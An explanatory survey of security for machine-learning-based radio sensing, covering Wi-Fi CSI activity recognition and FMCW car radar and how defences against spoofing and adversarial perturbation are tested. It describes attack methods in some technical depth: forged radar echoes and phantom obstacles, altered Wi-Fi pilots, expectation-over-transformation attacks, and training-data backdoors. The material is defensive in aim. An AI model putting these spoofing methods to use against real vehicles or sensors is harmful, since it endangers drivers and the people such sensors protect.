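# Defending machine-learning-based radio sensing against manipulation

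## What is learned RF sensing, and where can an attacker interfere?

Radio-frequency (RF) sensing infers the presence, position, movement or identity of people and objects from the radio signals they reflect or disturb. Radar is its oldest form. According to *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (Du, Hua and colleagues, 2023), research groups have done something similar indoors with ordinary Wi-Fi equipment since the early 2000s. A person who crosses a room changes how radio waves travel between the router and, say, a television, and software can detect that change in measurements the receiver already makes to decode data. The person doesn't need to carry a device, and radio passes through walls that would block a camera.

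The measurements are hard for people to interpret. A fall, for example, appears as a pattern in thousands of numbers that no simple formula describes. Most current systems therefore end with a model, usually a neural network, trained on labelled recordings to turn new measurements into an answer, such as a fall, a wave of the hand or a pedestrian ahead. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a general survey of RF sensing, attributes the field's security problems to the model's dependence on data from a space that anyone with a radio can enter.

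RF sensing is already used outside the laboratory. Cars use millimetre-wave radar to find obstacles. Wi-Fi sensing was held back mainly by a lack of access, because most chip makers kept the channel measurements private and researchers had to rely on a few old network cards. The IEEE, which develops the Wi-Fi standards, set out to change this with an amendment called 802.11bf, which gives devices from different makers a common procedure for taking sensing measurements. The amendment appeared on September 26, 2025, according to the IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *802.11 Wireless Local Area Networks* page. It covers the licence-free bands between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz (IEEE, 2025). Fall detection is among the uses that Du and colleagues list.

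Motion alerts have already reached ordinary homes. The American internet provider Comcast presented WiFi Motion, which notifies customers when something moves in the house, on August 18, 2026, according to Webnews's *Puoi trasformare il router di casa in un rilevatore di movimento*. According to SlashGear's *Millions Of Comcast Routers Are Now Wi-Fi Powered Motion Detectors*, the router monitors its links to as many as five connected devices and estimates the size of a movement from how much it disrupts them, which lets customers filter out pets. This need not involve a neural network. The feature is off by default, and SlashGear cautions that it is not a true home security system. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) notes in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* that Comcast does not guarantee its performance. Still, it has a setting for when people are away, and an alert in that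 setting serves as a burglar alarm.

### From a Wi-Fi packet to a label

Wi-Fi divides its channel into many narrow frequencies, the subcarriers. Every packet carries pilot symbols on them, complex numbers that the standard fixes in advance. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?*, write the received signal on one subcarrier as

r = hs + n,

where s is the pilot, n is noise, and h is a complex number that describes what the room did to the signal on its way. Because s is known, the receiver can estimate h by division: ĥ = r/s. (The usual least-squares formula comes to the same thing with one pilot per subcarrier.) The size of ĥ gives the weakening of the signal at that frequency and its angle gives the phase shift. The estimates for all subcarriers together are the channel state information, or CSI.

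Movement shows in CSI because h is a sum over many paths. Part of the signal arrives directly, while other parts reflect off the wall or a person's chest, each with its own delay. At 5 GHz the wavelength is about 6 cm, so if the chest moves and lengthens its path by 3 cm, its reflection goes from reinforcing the direct signal to weakening it, or the reverse. The effect differs between subcarriers, so CSI carries much more information than a single reading of signal strength.

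One packet gives one column of numbers. Software stacks the columns from successive packets into a matrix, with frequency along one side and time along the other, removes the offsets that the hardware introduces, and in many systems keeps only the magnitudes. The classifier's input is then much like an image. In NTU-Fi, a public laboratory dataset used in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025), each sample has 3 antenna channels, 114 subcarriers and 250 points in time, or 85,500 numbers. The activity set has only 1,200 samples in six classes. The classifier computes a score for every label, and the system reports the label with the highest score.

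### From a chirp to a detection

The radar that most current sensing research uses is of the frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) kind. It sends a chirp, a tone whose frequency rises steadily at a slope S. An object at range R returns the chirp after a delay of τ = 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the outgoing tone has climbed by Sτ. The radar mixes the outgoing and incoming signals and filters out everything except their difference, which is a steady tone at the beat frequency

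f = Sτ = 2RS/c.

With a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, a beat frequency of 2 MHz means that the echo lags by 2/30 of a microsecond, or about 67 nanoseconds. Radio waves travel 20 metres in that time, there and back, so the object is 10 metres away. Each additional metre adds 200 kHz to the beat frequency. Several objects produce several tones at once, and a Fourier transform separates them.

Measuring speed requires more than one chirp. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, the wavelength is 3.9 mm. If an object moves 1 mm closer between two chirps, the round trip shortens by 2 mm, which shifts the phase of the object's tone by about half a cycle. A second Fourier transform, taken across a series of chirps, converts this phase change into speed. The output is the range-Doppler map, a grid with distance on one axis and speed on the other, in which an object appears as a bright cell.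 A third transform, taken across the receiving antennas, adds the angle.

Some products use a classical detector, which reports an object wherever a cell in the map stands out far enough above the background noise. Others use a learned detector, which passes the map, or a point cloud computed from it, to a neural network that identifies what is there. The difference matters for security because some attacks work only on the network. Han and colleagues describe steel-foil tiles that hide objects from learned detectors but may not work against classical ones.

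### The points of attack

Neither chain checks where its input came from. The beat-frequency formula gives 10 metres for any echo that lags by 67 nanoseconds, whoever sent it. Dividing by s gives the right channel only if the transmitter sent s. The table traces the measurement from the air to the trained model.

| Point of attack | Access the attacker needs | Knowledge the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
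| Forged transmissions | A radio within range of the sensor | For radar, chirp slope and timing; for Wi-Fi, band and packet timing, plus a copy or imitation of the model to obtain a chosen answer |
| Reflectors in the scene | A place for an object in the sensor's view | Positions and angles; for some designs, the kind of detector |
| Altered pilots | Control of a device whose packets the receiver measures | The pilot format, which is public, and a copy or imitation of the model |
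| Altered data inside the device | Malicious firmware, or write access to the readings | The data format and a copy or imitation of the model |
| Poisoned training data | Write access to recordings or labels before training | The task and its labels; for a backdoor, a trigger that the attacker can reproduce later |

Forged transmissions are the classic case of spoofing, which means making a sensor measure an object, distance, speed or event that is not there. They are hard to time. With any FMCW radar, an error of 10 nanoseconds moves the false object by 1.5 metres, so early attackers had to know the victim's settings and synchronise with it. That requirement has since weakened. Han and colleagues cite MadRadar, which estimates an unknown radar's parameters while the radar is running and then inserts, removes or shifts objects. Against Wi-Fi sensing, one group caused activities to be mislabelled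 just by timing bursts of interference so that selected packets were lost.

A reflector avoids much of the timing problem because it returns the sensor's own signal. It may be a passive tag, an electronic device that shifts the echo's frequency, or a metasurface, which is a panel of small, electronically switchable reflectors. Han and colleagues report that a frequency-shifting device has fooled commercial car radars at more than 100 metres.

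An altered pilot scales the channel estimate, while a foreign signal adds an error to it. Ignoring noise, if the transmitter sends s′ instead of the pilot s, the receiver still divides by s and gets ĥ = h·s′/s, where h is the true channel. If a second transmitter instead adds a signal that arrives as a, the receiver gets ĥ = h + a/s. To produce a chosen error, an attacker using a second transmitter must allow for how the room changes its signal on the way to the receiver. An attacker who alters the pilot doesn't have to, because the false pilot travels the same path as the true one would have. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes point out that scaling by a factor α is the same as adding (α − 1) times the original, so both attacks can be described as added errors. For example, a pilot that is 10 per cent too strong is equivalent to an added error a tenth the size of the signal.

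An attacker inside the device needs no radio. Shahriar and colleagues list malicious firmware, other compromised software and stolen access to stored readings as ways in. The attacker can then write any value into the matrix, even one that no real channel could produce. An attacker can also target the training data, long before the sensor is switched on. They may flip labels so that the model learns worse, or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

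Other papers classify these attacks differently. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the other general survey, reviews more than 200 publications and sorts attacks on sensing systems by whether they act on the signal source, the channel or the sensed target. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) uses the same division. This division suits attacks that travel through the air but fits malware and poisoned labels poorly. It also has a place for the person in front of the sensor, whom the table omits. Where Wi-Fi is used to recognise people, an impostor may try to imitate the legitimate user's posture or hand geometry. *SoK* (Braga, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) lists such mimicry alongside the replay of old recordings and changes to the surroundings.

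### Small changes and their size

Geng and colleagues separate spoofing, which acts on the physical signal, from adversarial attacks, which act on the algorithm. Han and colleagues treat spoofing as a physical form of adversarial attack. The narrower usage is more helpful when it comes to defences, because an adversarial perturbation in the narrow sense has an exact definition. Let x be the input, for instance the CSI matrix, and let f be the model. A perturbation δ is adversarial if

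‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and the top-scoring label of f(x + δ) differs from that of f(x).

The double bars denote a norm, a measure of the size of δ, and ε is the attacker's budget. With p = 2, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it corresponds to signal energy. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single entry. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. In an example from Shahriar and colleagues, the user makes the gesture for turning on a light and the attacker wants it labeled "open the door".

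To find a suitable δ, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's error, which shows how to change each entry of x to increase the error. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every entry up or down by ε according to the sign of its gradient. Stronger methods take many small steps and bring δ back within the budget after each one. Random noise of the same size usually does little harm because it is not aligned with the gradient. An attacker can also compute one universal perturbation that works on most inputs, which is useful with radio because nobody can know the victim's next measurement in advance.

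For radio signals it is natural to state the budget in decibels. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes define the perturbation-to-signal ratio as

PSR = 10 log₁₀(‖δ‖₂² / ‖x‖₂²).

Some papers quote the attacker's budget as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, with the perturbation as the noise, so a larger number means a weaker attacker. The perturbation's norm, relative to the signal's, is at most 10 to the power −dB/20. A budget of 10 dB allows a perturbation with 0.316 of the signal's norm, or a tenth of its energy. At 20 dB the limit is 0.1 of the signal's norm, and at 40 dB it is 0.01. The ratio describes the values that enter the model, not the transmitter power needed to produce them, which also depends on distance, antennas and the receiver's own processing.

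An attack's success depends on how much the attacker knows about the model, as well as on the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, and often trains a substitute and hopes that a perturbation computed on it will also work on the target. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes compared the two on activity recognition with five kinds of model. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. At 5 dB, the largest budget they tried, the rate on the NTU-Fi data was 64.8 per cent for white-box attacks and 14.5 per cent for perturbations transferred from another model. Some of the gap may arise because the transferred attacks were given fewer optimisation steps.

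These figures come from editing data files, which is easier than attacking over the air with real radio signals or reflectors. An over-the-air perturbation has to survive the receiver's filters and automatic gain control, and it cannot change abruptly from one subcarrier or millisecond to the next, because real channels vary smoothly. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes imitated some of these limits in software by spreading each perturbation over neighbouring frequencies, smoothing it in time and matching it to the correlation between antennas. Averaged over models and budgets, white-box success against activity recognition fell from 53.5 to 27.1 per cent on NTU-Fi and from 75.4 to 19.3 per cent on CSI-Bench, a dataset from commercial smart-home devices in five real environments.

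Results varied widely between models, and in one case, targeted attacks on person identification in CSI-Bench, the constraints raised the success rate from 2.2 to 5.4 per cent instead of lowering it. The experiment involved no radio transmissions, so the figures with the constraints are estimates of over-the-air risk, and a test with real radios is still needed. The figures without the constraints apply to an attacker with malware inside the device.

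### Three layers of defence

Han and colleagues sort defences by the layer at which they act. At the physical level, the defender changes the equipment or its surroundings, for example by using a higher-resolution radar, shielding against outside signals, or adding a camera to check the radio measurements. At the signal level, the defender changes what the sensor transmits so that an attacker cannot prepare a matching forgery. This includes randomising chirp settings and encrypting the Wi-Fi field that receivers use to estimate the channel. At the model level, the defender trains the model on examples of attacks or adds a detector for suspicious inputs. Protecting the training data also fits at this level, though their survey's table of defences does not list it. Geng and colleagues instead distinguish active defences, which detect and respond to an attack in progress, from passive ones,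 which a designer builds into the system beforehand.

A defence at one layer leaves some of the attacks in the table unaddressed. Random chirps do not help against malware that edits the readings after reception, and they may do little against a reflector that returns whatever arrives. Training against small perturbations does not address a forged car 10 metres ahead, which adds a full-strength bright cell to the range-Doppler map and can look just like the real cars in the model's training data. A guarantee that the model's answer will hold for every δ up to a tenth of the signal's norm does not cover a change that large.

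Surveys find limited evidence of how well these defences work. Han and colleagues found that most studies discuss possible countermeasures without giving detailed designs or testing them thoroughly. Braga and colleagues found a similar problem in Wi-Fi biometrics, where studies report average accuracy but seldom report how often the system accepts an impostor or which users face most of the risk. Even when a defence has been tested, the tests may have included only attackers who did not know about it. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it, is a much harder test.

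## How is a defence tested against an attacker who knows it?

Most defences rely on a feature that known attacks share. The people who wrote those attacks had no reason to avoid that feature, but an attacker who has read about the defence does. In image recognition, for example, Roth and colleagues published a detector in 2019 that adds random noise to an input many times and measures how far the model's scores for each label move. The scores hardly moved for clean images but moved a lot for the adversarial images of the time. They claimed a detection rate of 71.4 per cent.

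In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain why known attacks trigger the detector. Some push the model to an abnormally high confidence in the wrong label. Others stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the input so close to the boundary between two labels that a little noise changes the label back. To avoid both problems, Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image of another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same scores as that image. The detection rate fell to 17 per cent. When they also averaged the search over the detector's random noise, it fell to zero, below the rate for clean images, and the model mislabelled every attacked image.

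Testers use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the attacker be given the complete specification of the defence and be restricted only by the threat model, the tester's list of what the attacker knows and can do. In a white-box test, the attacker knows both the model and the defence. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. Athalye and colleagues also argue against capping the attacker's computing time, because a defence that only slows an attack from one second to ten has not made the model more robust.

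### Building the attack

An ordinary attack looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that makes the model's error L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, where y is the true label. Suppose the defender adds a detector that computes a suspicion score D for every input. The direct adaptation is to put that score into the attacker's objective:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λD(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

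The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying unnoticed. If the defence is a filter in front of the model, the attacker attacks the filter and model as a single function. Tramèr and colleagues advise adding terms only when a simpler objective has failed, since a search that must satisfy several terms often does badly on all of them. Their score-matching attack cut the detection rate to 17 per cent before they added anything to account for the noise.

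Random defences need a further step. If the system transforms its input at random before classifying it, a gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation, which means averaging the gradient over many draws:

∇E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(f(tᵢ(x + δ)), y),

where t₁ to tₙ are transformations that the attacker samples from the defence's own distribution. Athalye and colleagues tried this on a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack and had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging brought the accuracy to 0.0 per cent. Against another randomised defence, ten draws per step were enough.

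An attack that averages over a defence's random draws can succeed only if a single perturbation works for most of them. Such a perturbation existed for random image resizing because a resized image is still nearly the same image. There may be none for a radar that changes its chirp from one moment to the next, which would give the defence real strength, but the tester has to try the averaged attack to find out.

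The third step is to check why an attack failed. Gradient attacks use the model's gradient to find an input that fools it, and a defence can make that gradient useless without making the model any more robust. For example, if a defence rounds the input, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is then zero and the attack makes no progress, although a somewhat larger change would still fool the model. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. They circumvented six of those completely and one partially.

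One of the six defences turned each pixel into a row of on-off values, and its designers had measured 50 per cent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the model normally but replaced the on-off step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to zero. Radio systems contain many such steps. In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had to replace rounding, sign and maximum-picking functions in the preprocessing for two wireless models with smooth versions before they could attack the models.

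The test is flawed if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random guessing finds perturbations that the gradient search missed. The attack's success rate should also rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100 per cent when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker could then replace the recording of a fall with one of an empty room. A lower figure means that the search is broken.

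By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test of some kind. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of these defences to illustrate different ideas, and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. Because of how they chose the thirteen, the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. Many of the original testers had reused an attack built to break some earlier defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. A competent attack can also fail. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples.

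### From edited files to real radio

In image research the attacker can usually set the pixels, but a radio attacker outside the device has no such access to the model's input, so testers must also decide how much of the physical path to include. The least realistic tests edit the data after feature extraction, for example by adding δ to a finished CSI matrix. More realistic tests compute a waveform, pass it through a model of the channel and the receiver, and extract the features from the simulated signal. In over-the-air tests, the attacker transmits a real signal to a physical receiver.

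Tests on edited data overstate the danger from an outsider, though not from malware inside the device. An over-the-air test can understate the danger. If the attack works, the danger is real, at least in that room, but if it fails, the cause may be one team's antenna, timing or patience. Geng and colleagues list noise and attenuation among the obstacles to physical attacks, and a better-equipped attacker can overcome some of that. Tests on simulated waveforms may overstate or understate the danger, depending on what the simulation assumes about the attacker. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes constrained their Wi-Fi perturbations, which places their test between edited data and a full simulation.

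Liu and colleagues measured how much the physical path weakens an attack. Their attacker had one antenna and was not synchronised with the victim. It could not see the victim's input, so it used a universal perturbation. It estimated its own channel to the base station by listening to the station's transmissions, since radio takes the same path in both directions. It did not know the phase and timing errors, so it used expectation over transformation to average over random values of them.

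The attack was tested over the air against FIRE, a communication system that predicts one radio channel from another. It lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of FIRE's predictions by an average of 4.06 dB, from about 17.8 dB, using less than 5 per cent of the user signal's power. A universal perturbation that ignored the physical path did about half as much damage, no more than random noise. In simulation, an attacker who could see the input lowered the ratio by 10.97 dB, compared with 7.77 dB for the realistic attacker.

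The second target, DLoc, locates a transmitting device from the signals at four routers. Liu and colleagues lacked the robot needed to collect new data, so they simulated this attack on recorded channels. With a larger budget, the attack raised the median error of 1.04 metres by 0.71 metres. Random noise raised it by 2 centimetres according to one passage of the paper and 8 according to another. Neither system senses people from reflections, so the study is early evidence about the radio path more than about activity recognition. The attack was also slow, taking 13 seconds to compute one perturbation tailored to a channel that changes when people move.

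In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) assumed a far more capable attacker, whose target is the kind of scanner that airports use on passengers. The attacker knows the scanner's positions, timing and waveform, can reconstruct the signal the scanner receives, and transmits in sync with the scanner. Dorje and colleagues justify some of these assumptions by noting that an attacker could install an identical scanner and study it. The attacker chooses the strength and phase of its signal at each scanning position to bring the reconstructed image as close as possible to a chosen image, with a penalty for power.

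The researchers recorded real echoes and real attack signals with two radar boards but combined them in software, because low-cost hardware cannot stay synchronised precisely enough and a single scan can take hours. Getting one usable attack recording often took many trials. In the simulation, the attacker could hide an object or replace it with another in images from all ten reconstruction algorithms. Hiding an object took on average 0.23 times the scanner's signal power with the five classical algorithms and 4.6 times with the five learned ones. When attack power was capped at a tenth of the scanner's, the classical algorithms remained highly vulnerable, but the learned ones produced images closer to the true scene than to the one the attacker intended.

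The results do not yet show that learning makes a scanner safer. Three of the five learned algorithms worked only on simulated data, so the two groups did not face quite the same inputs. A neural network may also have given the attacker a harder search problem, which would look the same in the results as real robustness. The perfect synchronisation probably overstates the danger to an actual airport.

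The most recent of these attacks is much closer to a real-world attack. In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026), the router is the attacker, and it alters the pilots at the start of each packet. The aim is to stop a device from recognising people's activities without consent, but the same method would work against a sensor that its owner wants to trust. The attack requires no knowledge of the victim's model, its sampling rate or when its input window begins, but the attacker still needs labelled recordings of the activities to train a substitute model.

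Kim and colleagues computed perturbations on the substitute model, then trained a small network to imitate them from only the five latest channel measurements. The network runs in 0.6 milliseconds, avoiding the delay that hampered Liu and colleagues. On recorded data, this was the only remote attack they tried that reduced every tested model to random guessing. To halve the model's accuracy, it needed at most 1.6 dB more perturbation than attacks that edit the data directly. The gap is small because a false pilot travels the same path as the true one.

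The researchers then transmitted the perturbation with software-defined radios. At −4 dB relative to the pilots, the attack cut accuracy by more than half, while 99.7 per cent of packets still arrived intact. At low perturbation levels, it worked better over the air than in the offline calculation, so the simulation slightly underestimated the danger in this case. But a perturbation of −4 dB is not small. It is about 63 per cent of the pilot's amplitude, if the decibels follow the usual convention for amplitudes. Ordinary Wi-Fi chips also don't let software rewrite the pilots, so the attacker needs special radio hardware or the manufacturer's cooperation.

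Kim and colleagues also briefly tested the attack against two defences. It did better than other attacks against adversarial training, but lost much of its effect against a filter based on principal component analysis, which keeps only the main patterns of variation in the data. They left adapting the attack to such defences for future work. So the filter, like Roth's detector in 2019, has passed a test against an attack that was not designed to defeat it.

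### Reading the numbers

Not all papers define "attack success" as the share of attempts that succeed. Kim and colleagues define it as the relative loss of accuracy, (A₀ − A)/A₀, where A₀ is the accuracy before the attack and A the accuracy during it. If an attack reduces accuracy from 90 to 45 per cent, its success is 50 per cent by this definition, although the model is wrong 55 per cent of the time. If it reduced the same model to guessing at random among five equally common activities, its success would be 78 per cent.

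Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. When testers try several attacks, they should count an input only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. For example, if a model classifies every clean input correctly and each of two attacks causes errors on a different 30 per cent of inputs, its robust accuracy is 70 per cent against either attack alone but 40 per cent against an attacker who can choose between them. If there is also a detector, an attack succeeds only when the model misclassifies the input and the detector does not flag it, and testers should check both conditions on the same inputs.

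A detector usually gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random manipulated input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

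A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless at the false-alarm rate an operator tolerates. A detector that catches no attacks below a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and all of them above it has an AUC of 0.95. So does one that catches 90 per cent of attacks with no false alarms and does no better than chance on the rest. If the operator tolerates 1 per cent false alarms, the first catches no attacks and the second catches about 90 per cent. Reporting the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate shows this difference.

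Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a sensor that runs continuously. A system that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, and 1 per cent of those is 864 false alarms. If an attacker manipulates ten seconds of that day and the detector catches nine of them, roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. Reducing false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about 0.001 per cent, and a test set of a thousand clean recordings is far too small to establish that. Requiring several alarms in a row helps less than it would if errors were independent, because whatever confuses the detector in one second is often still there in the next.

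### Questions to ask of a reported defence

- Did the testers design an attack for this defence, or reuse one that existed before it?
- If the defence makes random choices, did the attack average over them?
- When the attack failed, did the testers rule out useless gradients, for instance by showing that it succeeds with an unlimited budget?
- Did they edit data, simulate waveforms or transmit, and who could obtain the access and timing that they gave the attacker?
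- How large was the manipulation, and would the test have covered a full-strength forged object?
- What is the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, and how many false alarms a day does that mean in a room the system has not seen before?

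## Can an unpredictable waveform keep out forged echoes?

A forger can make an FMCW radar detect a car that isn't there by transmitting a copy of the radar's chirp. Because the radar computes distance from the delay alone, an extra delay d moves the false object away by cd/2, or 15 metres for every 100 nanoseconds. The forger gives the object a speed by shifting the copy's phase by the same amount from each chirp to the next, as motion would shift a real echo. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, controlled both distance and speed with a single rogue radar, so the two changed together as the laws of motion require, and a check for implausible movement would probably have missed the phantom. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, report what they believe is the first fully wireless attack on automotive-grade radars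 at 76–78 GHz, with several moving phantoms at chosen angles.

The hard part is timing. Suppose the forger stands at distance D from the radar and needs a reaction time r between hearing a chirp and transmitting the copy. The copy reaches the radar 2D/c + r after the chirp left, so the false object appears at D + cr/2, which is always farther away than the forger. Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, put the time needed to recognise a chirp at 1 to 3 microseconds on fast hardware. That alone places the object 150 to 450 metres behind the forger. (An example in the same paper, an object at 50 metres forged from 38.75 metres away, would need a reaction within 75 nanoseconds.)

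Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by predicting when a chirp would be sent instead of reacting to it. Their equipment recognised a chirp, waited for several frames (a frame is the series of chirps that the radar processes together) and transmitted a copy when a later chirp was due. From 20 metres away, it made a false obstacle appear 13 metres in front of a test car. The radar's output went to Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving program, which in one scenario did not move the car when a traffic light turned green.

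A forger can predict an ordinary radar's signal because the radar sends the same chirp at regular intervals. If the radar secretly changes its chirps, the forger's copy no longer matches what the radar is sending.

### What happens to an outdated copy

Let the radar's chirp start at frequency f₀ with slope S, and let the forger's copy start at f₀′ with slope S′ and arrive after a delay τ. At time t into the chirp, the radar's mixer produces the difference frequency

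f(t) = S′τ + (f₀ − f₀′) + (S − S′)t.

If the forger copies the chirp perfectly, only Sτ remains, the steady tone of an ordinary object. A real echo always matches because the radar mixes it with the same chirp that produced it, so the radar can change its settings and still see real objects. The table shows the effect on a forger who still uses the old settings. It assumes a 30-microsecond chirp with a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, at which each metre of distance adds 200 kHz to the tone's frequency.

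| Setting | Change made by the radar | Effect on the false object |
|---|---|---|
| Start frequency | 2 MHz higher | It moves 10 metres away. A change of 100 MHz would usually put its tone outside the receiver's filter |
| Slope | 31 instead of 30 MHz per microsecond | Its tone sweeps through 30 MHz, which smears it over about 150 metres |
| Timing | Chirp starts 100 nanoseconds early | It moves 15 metres away |
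| Phase | New random phase for every chirp | Its distance stays the same, but it has no definite speed |

To measure speed, the radar adds up the contributions of N chirps. Those from a real object line up, so their unit amplitudes add to N and the power is N². The forged contributions have independent random phases and largely cancel, which spreads their energy over every speed at that distance and leaves an average power of N in each speed cell. With 128 chirps per frame, as in the radar that Sun and colleagues attacked, the false object's peak falls by a factor of 128, or 21 dB.

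A forger can make up for a loss of that size because a forged signal travels only one way, while an echo weakens on the way out and again on the way back. Formulas in Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, imply that, with equal transmitters and antennas, a direct signal from distance D is stronger than the echo of an object at D by a factor of 4πD²/σ. Here σ is the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects. For a vehicle with a cross-section of 10 square metres at 50 metres, the factor is about 3,100, or 35 dB. Random phases remove 21 dB of this, so the smeared forgery can still be 14 dB stronger than the echo of a real car at the same distance. The forger may therefore be able to hide a real car, even though the forgery no longer looks like a convincing one.

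### Random silences

In PyCRA, a simpler scheme from 2015, the sensor stops transmitting at random moments and keeps listening. Once the last real echo has arrived, any remaining signal must come from another source. A forger who transmits by prediction doesn't know about the silence, so they keep transmitting and are detected. Sun and colleagues describe PyCRA as a defence for magnetic and RFID sensors. To use it, an FMCW radar would have to keep its internal chirp running while the transmitter is off, so that it could mix the incoming signal with the chirp.

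In 2016, Shin and others used faster sampling to counter defenses based on silences. A sensor examines the incoming signal only at its sampling instants, so a forger who samples more often can detect a silence and stop transmitting before the sensor takes the sample that would expose the attack. Both the defender and the forger can then move to faster converters. This method addresses silences and does not show that a forger can follow random phases or frequencies.

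On a car radar, the forger would have a further advantage. A radar that has to detect objects 150 metres away must wait a full microsecond after switching off before it can check for forged signals, because real echoes are still arriving. The equipment of Sun and colleagues worked reliably at up to 26 metres. At that distance, the end of the radar's signal takes 87 nanoseconds to reach the forger, and the end of the forged signal takes another 87 to reach the radar. The forger therefore has about 830 nanoseconds to detect the silence and stop transmitting. Faster sampling doesn't shorten this interval, which depends on the range the radar has to cover.

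### A new phase or frequency for every chirp

Sun and colleagues replaced the silences with changes to the chirp. The radar gives each chirp a random parameter as a challenge and checks whether the returning signal carries it. When they randomised the starting phase, the forged signal produced a smear without a distinct peak, as the calculation above predicts. When they randomised the start frequency, the forger had no meaningful effect on the radar's output. They also proposed randomising the slope but did not test it in these experiments.

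The forger in the phase experiment always transmitted with a phase of zero, as someone unaware of the defence might. The result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against a forger who measures each chirp and adapts. The paper also doesn't report how often either method would accept a forged object or reject a real one.

Attackers have become better at learning a radar's settings. *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (Graff and Humphreys, 2023) describes an attacker with only an off-the-shelf radar and no prior knowledge of the target's chirps. Because this radar can receive only a narrow slice of the band at a time, the attacker listens at one fixed frequency, where each chirp produces a brief blip as it sweeps past. The pattern of blips repeats every frame, which reveals the frame's length. Listening at other frequencies then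 gives the slope and start of each chirp. The attacker then mixes the incoming signal with the estimated copy and corrects the estimate until the result is as sharp as a real echo.

Graff and Humphreys tested this in simulation, with the two radars 50 metres apart and moving at 14 metres per second relative to each other. By the twelfth frame, half of the signal's power lay within about 0.54 metres of distance. The attacker had also recovered a random phase code that the target applied to its chirps. However, the target used the same code in every frame, and the whole method assumes that frames repeat. It has not been tried on a radar that draws new settings for each frame. The simulation also stopped before the attacker transmitted anything.

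Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) went further in *MadRadar*, running their attack in real time on a software-defined radio. TechRadar's *Ghost in a car shell* reports that estimating the victim's settings takes up to a quarter of a second. The radar that Sun and colleagues attacked would send about 59 frames in that time. Keeping fixed settings secret therefore protects a car radar from this attack for at most a quarter of a second. The figure doesn't show that the attack could estimate settings that change with every frame, let alone with every chirp.

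So secret settings offer little protection unless they also change. How fast they must change depends on how fast the forger can react.

### Changes between pulses and within them

Military radar has dealt with forged echoes for decades. Since the 1990s, jammers have used digital radio-frequency memory, which records a radar pulse and plays it back almost perfectly with a chosen delay and frequency shift. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) distinguishes jammers that replay a whole earlier pulse from those that sample pieces of the current pulse and send them back at once. A radar that changes its frequency or timing between pulses defeats whole-pulse replay, because the recording is out of date when the jammer plays it. To counter partial replay, the radar has to vary the signal within the pulse, for example with a frequency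 or phase code, so that the jammer cannot coherently rebuild the pulse from its pieces.

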